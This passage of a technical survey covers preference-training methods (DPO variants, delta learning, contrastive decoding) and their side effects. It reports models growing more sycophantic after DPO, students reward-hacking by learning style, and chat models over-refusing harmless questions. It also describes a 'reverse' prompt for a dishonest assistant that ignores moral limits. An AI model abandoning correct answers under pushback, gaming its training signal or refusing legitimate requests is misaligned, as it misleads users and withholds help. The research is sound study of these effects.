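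They then used the score to filter the refusal data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. They corrected the scores for length first, because pairs with long rejected answers tend to score high. Training on the filtered pairs no longer lowered the refusal rate. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

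### Why squeezing alone does not explain displacement

Ren and Sutherland attributed the fall in the chosen answers' probability to squeezing. Razin and colleagues object that Ren and Sutherland's calculation leaves out the half of the DPO loss that favours the chosen answer.

Suppose training prefers B to D in the four-answer example. The push against D raises A's logit by 0.70 and the push for B lowers it by 0.70, so the two cancel. They also cancel for C. B's logit rises by 1 and D's falls by 1, which raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.41 and lowers A's from 0.70 to 0.52. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen answer never loses probability in this simple setting, where answers are single tokens and the hidden embedding stays fixed. Displacement therefore requires the embedding to move, as it does in a real model.

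Squeezing may still contribute when answers are longer. Once two answers differ by a word, the model predicts the rest of each from different preceding text, so the two pushes no longer act on the same logits and can't cancel exactly. Some researchers use "squeezing" and "displacement" interchangeably, as in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, but squeezing is one possible cause of displacement.

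Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one DPO step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly changed unrelated answers. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen answers lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarity between answers in different pairs, since pushing one answer down also lowers the probability of similar ones.

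### Gradient-Gated DPO

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the push against a rejected answer once the model already finds it very unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's shift in the DPO loss by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - g\,s(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(m - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. The gate is 0.99 at $m = 0.2$, 0.5 at $m = 0.1$ and 0.01 at $m = 0.01$. In the four-answer example, it would shrink the push against D so much that A would rise only from 0.700 to 0.701. The weight in NPO fades too, but it depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen since training began, not on its current probability.

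The gate also prolongs the push in favour of the chosen answer, because it makes the gap between the two shifts look smaller.

A second version replaces the geometric mean with the 10th percentile of the answer's token probabilities and lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.005. The table shows changes in log-probability after training Pythia-410M, a very small model, on a public preference dataset. IPO and Cal-DPO are variants of DPO that train toward a fixed gap and fixed scores, respectively, instead of an ever larger gap.

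| Method | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | +8.86 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | +8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |
| Gated DPO, bottom tenth | +1.30 | −3.86 | +8.90 |

Both gates reversed the fall in the chosen answers' probability and greatly reduced the damage to unrelated answers. The second gate always keeps at least 44% of the push, so it can't be working by switching the push off. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, in the second row, did not help the chosen answers here. Cal-DPO has no gate but did nearly as well, which suggests that a large part of the problem is that DPO rewards widening the gap without limit.

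Mouiche and Bahi repeated the test with four models on two datasets, and the chosen answers gained with the gate in all eight cases. The effect of ordinary DPO varied a lot between models. It lowered the chosen answers by 6.24 on Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B, trained on the same data.

The evidence for better answers is more limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, and Mouiche and Bahi leave standard benchmarks and safety tests to future work. The gated models also separate chosen from rejected answers less strongly. The gate would not necessarily have prevented the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues found, because it responds to how unlikely a rejected answer is, not to how similar it is to the chosen one. The models in that experiment had written the rejected refusals themselves, so the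 gate would probably have left most of the early push against them in place.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

Pushing answers down can also improve a model when there are no chosen answers to push up. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They separated the two rewards, training one model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones.

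The experiments used 7,500 problems, with eight answers to each in every round. The table shows the percentage of problems in MATH and the harder AIME 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at the first attempt, and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that use both kinds of answer.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
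|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone gave nearly all of the first-attempt gain on MATH. It also kept the model's answers varied, so the model still solved as many problems in 256 attempts as it did before training. Training on correct answers alone lowered the 256-attempt score by almost six points. The differences at 256 attempts on AIME are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

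Probability moves as it does in the four-answer example, but under better conditions. The model writes the wrong answers itself, so most penalties fall on likely ones. An answer with a probability of 0.01 comes up only about once in 100 samples. If A is a common mistake and B is correct, pushing down A raises B from 0.20 to 0.28. The other likely answers are also often good. Before training, the model solved 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so probability taken from a mistake had a fair chance of going to a correct solution. Once the model stops making a mistake, it no longer produces examples of it to penalise.

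Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, support the view that this training brings out abilities a model already has. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its first-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on. Training on correct answers alone made the model worse.

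Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones have different effects partly because training uses only a sample of the model's possible answers. The total probabilities of correct and wrong answers sum to one, so raising the first and lowering the second are the same goal. Averaged over every answer the model could write, the two kinds of training also have the same gradient. With only eight answers per problem, however, rewarding the correct ones favours the solutions that happened to be sampled at the expense of other correct solutions, which penalising the wrong ones doesn't do.

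Using the model's own answers isn't enough by itself, since Razin and colleagues also took their refusal pairs from the models they trained. But most of the rejected answers in those pairs were refusals that the models should have kept, while every penalised answer in the mathematics experiment was wrong.

Even so, performance declined when Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong answers for hundreds of steps. Giving correct answers a tenth of the weight prevented this. They tested only Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics, and only problems with answers that a program can check. In 2026, Mu and colleagues found that penalizing wrong answers slightly lowered accuracy, and Pei and colleagues found that it made training unstable without an extra term.

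Penalising wrong answers can also hold back correct ones, because wrong answers contain many correct steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes this effect in GRPO as "lazy likelihood displacement", in which correct answers gain little probability or even lose some. Ren identifies the tokens in a wrong answer whose penalty would harm the correct ones, and penalises them less. This raised average scores on mathematics tests for several Qwen2.5 models.

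*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses reverse GRPO to train a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, which then serve as negative examples. Plausible mistakes should cause less squeezing than absurd ones, because the model in training is more likely to make them itself. But they also resemble correct answers more closely, which increases the risk of displacement. Delta learning instead takes its rejected answers from a much weaker model not trained to be wrong.

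## Delta learning and Olmo 3: rejected answers from a much weaker model

In delta learning, an ordinary small model writes the rejected answers, a larger model from the same family writes the chosen ones, and DPO trains a third model, the student, on the pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the student can learn more from the gap in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, than from either answer alone. Both of the models that write the answers may be worse than the student.

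The hypothesis is only that some pairs work, not that all do. In a pair that works, the chosen answer is no better than what the student already writes, so training the student to imitate it doesn't help. But training the student to prefer it to a worse answer makes the student write better answers than the chosen one.

### The first tests

Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every answer written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They trained two Llama models, either on the remaining pairs or on only the chosen answers. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

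| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The larger model's average fell 7.8 points when it was trained to imitate the weak answers, and rose 0.6 when it was trained to prefer them to weaker ones. That gain is small, but a second test gave a similar result. When Geng and colleagues trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, its average rose to 64.3. With the labels reversed it fell to 63.2, and with SFT on its own answers it fell to 62.7.

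A third test replaced quality with the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
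| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

Geng and colleagues present the 81.1 as strong support for their hypothesis, since no answer in that training set had more than three headings. The 81.1 is also evidence of overcorrection. The pairs taught the student to move away from answers with two headings but not how far to go, and it turned nearly every word into a heading and stopped writing ordinary paragraphs.

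### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Its correct label is 1 if its dot product with a hidden vector $\theta^*$ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. A model is another vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

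A stronger teacher $\theta_c$ gives each input a label $y_c$, and a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ gives it a label $y_r$. Training raises the student's log-probability of $y_c$ and lowers that of $y_r$ with equal weight. A single input therefore moves the student's vector in the direction

$$\big(y_c - \sigma(\theta \cdot x)\big)\,x - \big(y_r - \sigma(\theta \cdot x)\big)\,x = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The student's own prediction cancels out, and inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the movement is along

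$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The stronger teacher is closer in angle to $\theta^*$, so $v$ always points partly towards $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. But $v$ also contains the teachers' errors. Training improves the student at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_v)$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines for the two teachers and the student. The vectors $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's vector (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that lie at right angles to $\theta^*$. The right side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. With many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to right angles, so the right side is usually near zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and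 teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs work once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

The improvement can be tiny, though. If all the errors in this example are exactly at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Training roughly twice as far brings it back to its starting 80%, and training further lowers it below that.

The result for most teacher pairs also assumes that the teachers' errors are random. Real teachers learn from much the same text as the student, and a large model can have a fault that a small one lacks. Such a fault becomes part of $v$, and the student learns it along with the improvement.

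### Matching a more expensive recipe

Tülu 3 is an open chat model whose developers built its preference data from 271,000 prompts. They took answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with those of Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones with those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and used no judge. The same SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, reached 63.4 when trained on their pairs and 63.0 when trained on the original data.

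Qwen 2.5 3B isn't weaker than the student at everything, since it scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's 31.2. Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from pairing chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B with rejected answers from the 0.5B version. The 1.5B model averages 45.8, more than 11 points below the student, yet the student's average rose to 59.3. The student's score on school mathematics rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the 1.5B model scores only 66.2.

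Using model size to label the better answer worked about as well as using GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer to the 1.5B model's in 80.5% of pairs, and training with GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap between the paired models' scores widened to about 0.55 points, and then the gains levelled off. Pairing the 72B model's answers with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model made the student worse, and both pairings caused likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect the displacement did harm because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so training made good behaviour less likely.

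### How Olmo 3 used the recipe

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of these researchers work, used delta learning in Olmo 3 (2025), pairing preferred answers from Qwen3-32B with rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. An early 7-billion-weight version of its reasoning model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered this average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. However, the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2 under DPO.

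Qwen3-32B is much stronger than the student, with an average of 83.2, so this case doesn't quite match the hypothesis. The developers suspect that imitation failed because the student had already trained on better examples. The benefit of DPO lasted through reinforcement learning, after which the model averaged 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it, in one run each.

The developers filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, because they reasoned that a mistake in a rejected answer may provide a useful contrast. Better rejected answers had removed the gain from preference training, so the developers deliberately made them worse. On some tasks, adding more pairs stopped helping at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

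The preference data for the 7-billion-weight chat model combined 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs drawn from 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs based on longer conversations.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

The DPO stage also unintentionally made the chat model more prone to sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answers correctly, each followed by one of 11 objections such as "Are you sure?". Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

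They then trained the SFT model in other ways to find the cause.

| Training after SFT | Share of correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on the delta pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the delta pairs with labels swapped | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

Six other preference losses gave between 32% and 45%, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

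Qwen3-32B abandons only 13.6% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. The student trained on delta pairs was nearly three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B, whose answers it learned to prefer. The student in the headings test also exceeded the model whose answers it learned to prefer.

Swapping the labels lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%, so it doesn't fix the problem. Part of that drop comes from wordiness, since about a fifth of the answers gave no readable choice, mostly because they reached the length limit first. The increase in sycophancy also depends on the kind of objection. When the user names a particular wrong answer, the SFT model gives in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%.

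Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of the behaviour in the preference data. Just 4% of the pairs contain more than one exchange, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, the two answers differ only in quality. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with one of the user's opinions or beliefs. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. On this evidence, the visible content of the pairs should make the student slightly less sycophantic.

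### Why the student learns every difference

The labels in a delta pair record which model wrote each answer. Let $p_C$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models assign to an answer. Given two answers $a$ and $b$ without labels, the probability that the chosen model wrote $a$ is

$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b) + p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

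The DPO loss contains the same function $\sigma$, applied to $\beta\,s(a) - \beta\,s(b)$. It is therefore lowest when $\beta\,s(y)$ equals $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$ plus a constant, which means that the student's probabilities become

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This formula is the DExperts rule applied to whole answers, with the chosen model as the expert, the rejected model as the anti-expert, and $1/\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. The logarithm of the ratio is also the score that contrastive decoding uses. The formula has no term for quality, so if the chosen model is both more accurate and wordier than the rejected one, the student becomes more accurate and wordier. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the student can go well beyond either model, although real training stops long before it reaches this ideal.

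Blank and colleagues similarly argue that the natural predictor of the student's sycophancy is $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the two source models abandon correct answers. They trained 15 more students on pairings from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the log-ratio partly reflects size. Two pairings in which the smaller model is more sycophantic help separate sycophancy from size. The table shows the source models' own rates in brackets. The student's rate was 12.5% before DPO.

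| Chosen model | Rejected model | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

With OLMo 2, the student became more sycophantic when it learned to prefer the more sycophantic model, as the log-ratio formula predicts. With Qwen3, however, learning to prefer the slightly less sycophantic 14B model nearly doubled the student's rate of sycophancy. Some other difference between the Qwen models must matter too. The formula also doesn't explain how answers to ordinary prompts can contain information about the way a model reacts to an objection.

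Whatever makes the student sycophantic is spread thinly through the data. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's internal activity most resembled the change towards sycophancy, but the student was as sycophantic as before. The same technique had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000 pairs. Training on the 25,000 pairs that a second technique picked as most sycophantic left the student less than 3 points more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000 did.

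The number of pairs made more difference. Sycophancy was 14% with 10,000 delta pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000. About 75,000 pairs produced as much sycophancy as the full DPO stage, so discarding more than 70% of the data at random would not reduce it.

Drawing answers from many models helped reduce sycophancy. Tülu 3's original preference data, which GPT-4o judged, lowered it from 11.4% to 7.0%, while delta pairs from the two Qwen3 models on the same prompts raised it to 27.0%. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing source models with similar levels of sycophancy. That works for a fault the developer already knows how to measure, but the two models may also differ in faults that nobody has checked.

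### Which differences help with reasoning

The student learns wanted and unwanted differences together, so it matters which ones help. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decomposing the Delta*, using mathematics problems and the reasoning model Nemotron-8B as the student. Another language model scored every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, which is how well each step follows from the one before.

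They first kept s1-3B as the rejected model and tried stronger chosen models. The average gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 with s1-7B as the chosen model to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. The student's mathematics scores barely changed, but its scores on science and coding, which were not in the training data, rose steadily with the gap.

One experiment tested whether the correctness of final answers is what matters. It used four sets of pairs, all built from Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems. The student averaged 71.1% on mathematics before training, 73.0% after training to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones, and 71.9% after training to prefer one wrong solution to another. The other two sets produced scores between 71.9% and 73.0%, even though one of them preferred wrong solutions to correct ones.

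Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the reasoning, not in the final answer. A simpler possible explanation for the gain from preferring wrong solutions is that DPO on these solutions helps this student a little regardless of the labels. A set with random labels would have tested that. In the headings experiment, pairs without a gap had almost no effect.

On science questions, the two sets with wrong rejected solutions led to slightly higher scores (57.1% and 57.3%) than the two with correct ones (56.6% and 56.7%). This fits the idea that learning to avoid bad reasoning carries over to new subjects, but the difference is too small to rely on.

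Selecting pairs by quality gap reduced the amount of training data needed. Lee and colleagues started with 16,500 pairs, each preferring an answer from s1-32B to one from s1-3B. For each quality they tested, they kept the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in that quality. On hard mathematics, training on each subset gave a score within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Step coherence was the most consistently useful quality to select on.

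### Where fixed pairs of models fail

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that two fixed source models let the student satisfy the loss without learning about quality. Suppose the chosen model uses numbered lists in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. A classifier that looks only for lists, and guesses when both answers or neither has one, finds the chosen answer with accuracy

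$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r)$$

when $p_c$ is the larger share. With shares of 0.8 and 0.3, it is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models leaves this figure unchanged. An average over all prompts can also hide the problem, if the chosen model uses more lists in mathematics and fewer in coding. With many source models, the model that likes lists sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so style predicts the label less well.

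Real pairs can be very easy to tell apart. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on the formatting, but not the length, of answers to school mathematics problems. Its AUC was 0.83 for one pair of OLMo 2 models and 1.00, a perfect separation, for another pair of models.

In one experiment, fixed pairs of models rewrote all the answers in OLMo2-1B's preference data, which had come from many models and been ranked by a judge. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the rewritten data changed it by −0.14 points on average across five fixed pairs, and the best pair raised it by only 0.67. Six other student models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, also did worse when trained on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than on the original data, and three of them ended up below their starting scores.

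With fixed pairs, the students became about 27% more accurate at ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one, but their benchmark results were worse. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model improves its training score without improving at the task. The ranking accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because a wider quality gap would also make the pairs easier to rank. But together with the worse benchmark results, it suggests the students learned a good deal about style.

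These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who also matched judged data when they trained OLMo-2-7B, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8. The two groups used different source models and mostly different students. Length may partly explain the conflict, since Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs, compared with 55% for the chosen answers in the original data. Length can't fully explain it, because the OLMo 2 pairings had no such bias and still did badly.

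*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. The chosen answers came from the 7B version of ZeroSearch, a family of models that answer questions with a search tool, and the rejected answers came from the 3B version. Training on these pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require combining several facts. Across the paper's seven pairings, the chosen answers were correct more often, but in most pairs both answers were wrong, so checking them against the correct answer couldn't show which was better.

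Curci and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no judge. They took answers from nine models and ranked the models by their benchmark scores. Gemma-2-2B gained 2.00 points, up from 0.82 with the average fixed pair, and Qwen2-1.5B gained 1.45, up from 0.55. A third student gained slightly more than with the average fixed pair and a fourth slightly less. With the original judged data, the first two students had gained 3.83 and 3.18 points, so using more source models recovered only part of the loss. A judge that compares individual answers may well account for much of the rest, because it can reject a large model's answer when the small model's is better.

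## One model in both roles: harmful prompts, caught misbehaviour and inoculation prompting

In delta learning, the student picks up every difference between its two source models. A developer can avoid many of those differences by getting both the good and bad answers from one model, either by changing its instructions or by collecting the bad answers it gives without being told to.

### ROSE: subtracting a model's predictions under a harmful prompt

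Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, ran a chat model twice at every token. One run had a normal system prompt. The other had a "reverse" prompt, which described a dishonest assistant that answers every question and ignores moral and legal limits. If $z$ and $z^-$ are the logits from the two runs, the next token comes from

$$\text{softmax}\big(z - \alpha\, z^-\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions.

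At $\alpha = 1$, the same formula ruined the answers of Hu and colleagues' model. ROSE avoids this by keeping $\alpha$ below 1 and always taking the highest-scoring token. Only the order of the scores then matters, so doubling them all doesn't change the choice. At $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling gives $2z - z^-$, which is the anti-expert-only rule of DExperts at strength 1. Above $\alpha = 1$, the order reverses wherever the two runs agree, because each score becomes $(1-\alpha)z$, which is lowest for the most likely token. On CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible values, accuracy rose steadily up to $\alpha = 0.7$ but had dropped at 1.1.

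The table shows how often Alpaca-13B answered harmful questions safely, with ChatGPT as the judge.

| Generation | DangerousQA | HarmfulQA | XSTest, unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 71.5% | 60.3% | 74.5% |
| Reverse prompt | 18.0% | 26.4% | 47.0% |
| ROSE | 85.0% | 74.3% | 85.5% |

Part of the gain doesn't depend on the harmful wording. On CValues, Alpaca-7B scored 68.8% normally and 72.5% with ROSE. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the reverse prompt with nonsense, the model still scored 71.7%. The nonsense prompt gave slightly less than half the full gain on average across CValues and the Chinese and English versions of another safety test. But reverse prompts that did more damage when used alone gave larger gains when subtracted.

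ROSE left MMLU accuracy about the same and improved ratings of general answers. But XSTest also contains 250 safe questions that look dangerous, and Zhong and colleagues give no results for those. A method that pushes a model away from compliance may well make it refuse these safe questions.

### Self-CD: subtracting excess caution

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, used subtraction against this kind of overcorrection. Chat models often refuse harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, and a system prompt that stresses safety makes the problem worse. Their method, Self-CD, runs the model with and without such a prompt and treats the difference as excess caution:

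$$\text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{safe}} - \alpha\,(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{plain}})\big)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, only $z_{\text{plain}}$ remains, so the method is equivalent to removing the safety prompt. Shi and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 2.5$, which gives $2.5\,z_{\text{plain}} - 1.5\,z_{\text{safe}}$. This is again the anti-expert-only rule, with the safety-prompted model as the anti-expert.

On XSTest's safe questions, eight models refused an average of 37.2% with the safety prompt, about 21% without it, and 4.8% with Self-CD. Deleting the prompt would therefore have given about half of the improvement. Shi and colleagues chose $\alpha = 2.5$ using these questions, and refusals rose again at $\alpha = 3$. In side-by-side comparisons on dangerous questions, they found the answers almost as harmless as before.

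A later test on newer models found a clear loss of safety. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared Self-CD with the paper's own method, AdaCD, and with the same models given no system prompt. The table shows average refusal rates on three sets of harmless questions and three of malicious ones.

| Model | Method | Harmless questions refused | Malicious questions refused |
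|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 32.6% | 99.3% |
| | Self-CD | 19.9% | 91.5% |
| | AdaCD | 16.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 41.2% | 99.7% |
| | Self-CD | 36.5% | 94.5% |
| | AdaCD | 33.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.8% | 99.4% |
| | Self-CD | 8.7% | 93.4% |
| | AdaCD | 7.9% | 99.7% |

Self-CD also doubled the generation time and lowered GPT-4's average rating of answers to ordinary questions from 4.43 to 3.88, mostly because the answers became shallower and less helpful.

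AdaCD replaces the safety prompt with the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!", which isolates the model's refusal pattern more cleanly. It then decides at each token whether to add or subtract that pattern. If the most probable token is the same with and without the instruction, and about as probable, the model would probably refuse without the instruction, so AdaCD adds the pattern. Otherwise, AdaCD subtracts it. Because AdaCD changes only the opening tokens, it slows generation by 2% to 5%.

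Qi and colleagues also tried adding or subtracting the pattern every time. With constant subtraction, the three models refused 14.8% of harmless questions, compared with 19.2% under AdaCD, but it also lowered refusals of malicious questions to 97.5%. Constant addition raised refusals of harmless questions to 48.0%, compared with 29.5% for the unmodified models. Qi and colleagues didn't test ROSE, but they class it with methods that push towards refusal on every question, so the result for constant addition adds to the concern about overcorrection.

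*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar switch for questions about images, but a separate model decides whether to raise or lower the probability of a refusal.

### Prompting for bad answers to train against

A harmful prompt can also supply the rejected answer in preference pairs. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) put a short description before each answer in a pair, for example one calling for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. They automatically labelled the answer written under the good description as chosen. They then trained a preference model on these pairs and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

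They kept the two prompts as similar as possible, sometimes changing only one word, so that the answers would differ in harmfulness but not in style.

The model being trained was always LLaMA-7B, with no prior safety training. The table compares RLCD with two alternatives. In "scored pairs", the model writes two answers under the same prompt and a language model picks the better one. In "good answers only", LLaMA-7B learns by SFT from the answers written under the good description. Human raters' scores for the two methods add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. The GPT-4 figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD's answer.

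| Model that wrote the data | RLCD against | Harmlessness, people | Harmlessness, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, people | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Scored pairs | 5.62 to 3.38 | 84.8% | 5.88 to 3.12 | 85.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | Good answers only | 4.51 to 4.49 | 69.7% | 5.73 to 3.27 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA-30B | Scored pairs | 4.71 to 4.29 | 60.3% | 4.51 to 4.49 | 47.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | Good answers only | 4.80 to 4.20 | 64.5% | 5.72 to 3.28 | 74.9% |

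The second row is the closest test of what the bad answers add. They made the model much more helpful, but human raters did not find it more harmless than a model trained on the good answers alone, though GPT-4 did. The advantage over scored pairs shrank with the larger model, which could judge answers better. When Yang and colleagues had the models relabel RLCD's pairs, GPT-4 preferred the original labels for harmlessness 86% of the time with LLaMA-7B and 55% with LLaMA-30B.

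Labelling by prompt is also noisy. On 2,000 pairs labelled by people, the preference model trained on LLaMA-7B's answers agreed with the human choice about harmlessness 52.4% of the time, barely above chance, although a model trained on scored pairs agreed only 35.6% of the time. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that the answer to the good prompt isn't always the better one. Its method therefore has the model score both answers, again using a pair of contrasting prompts, before training on them with DPO.

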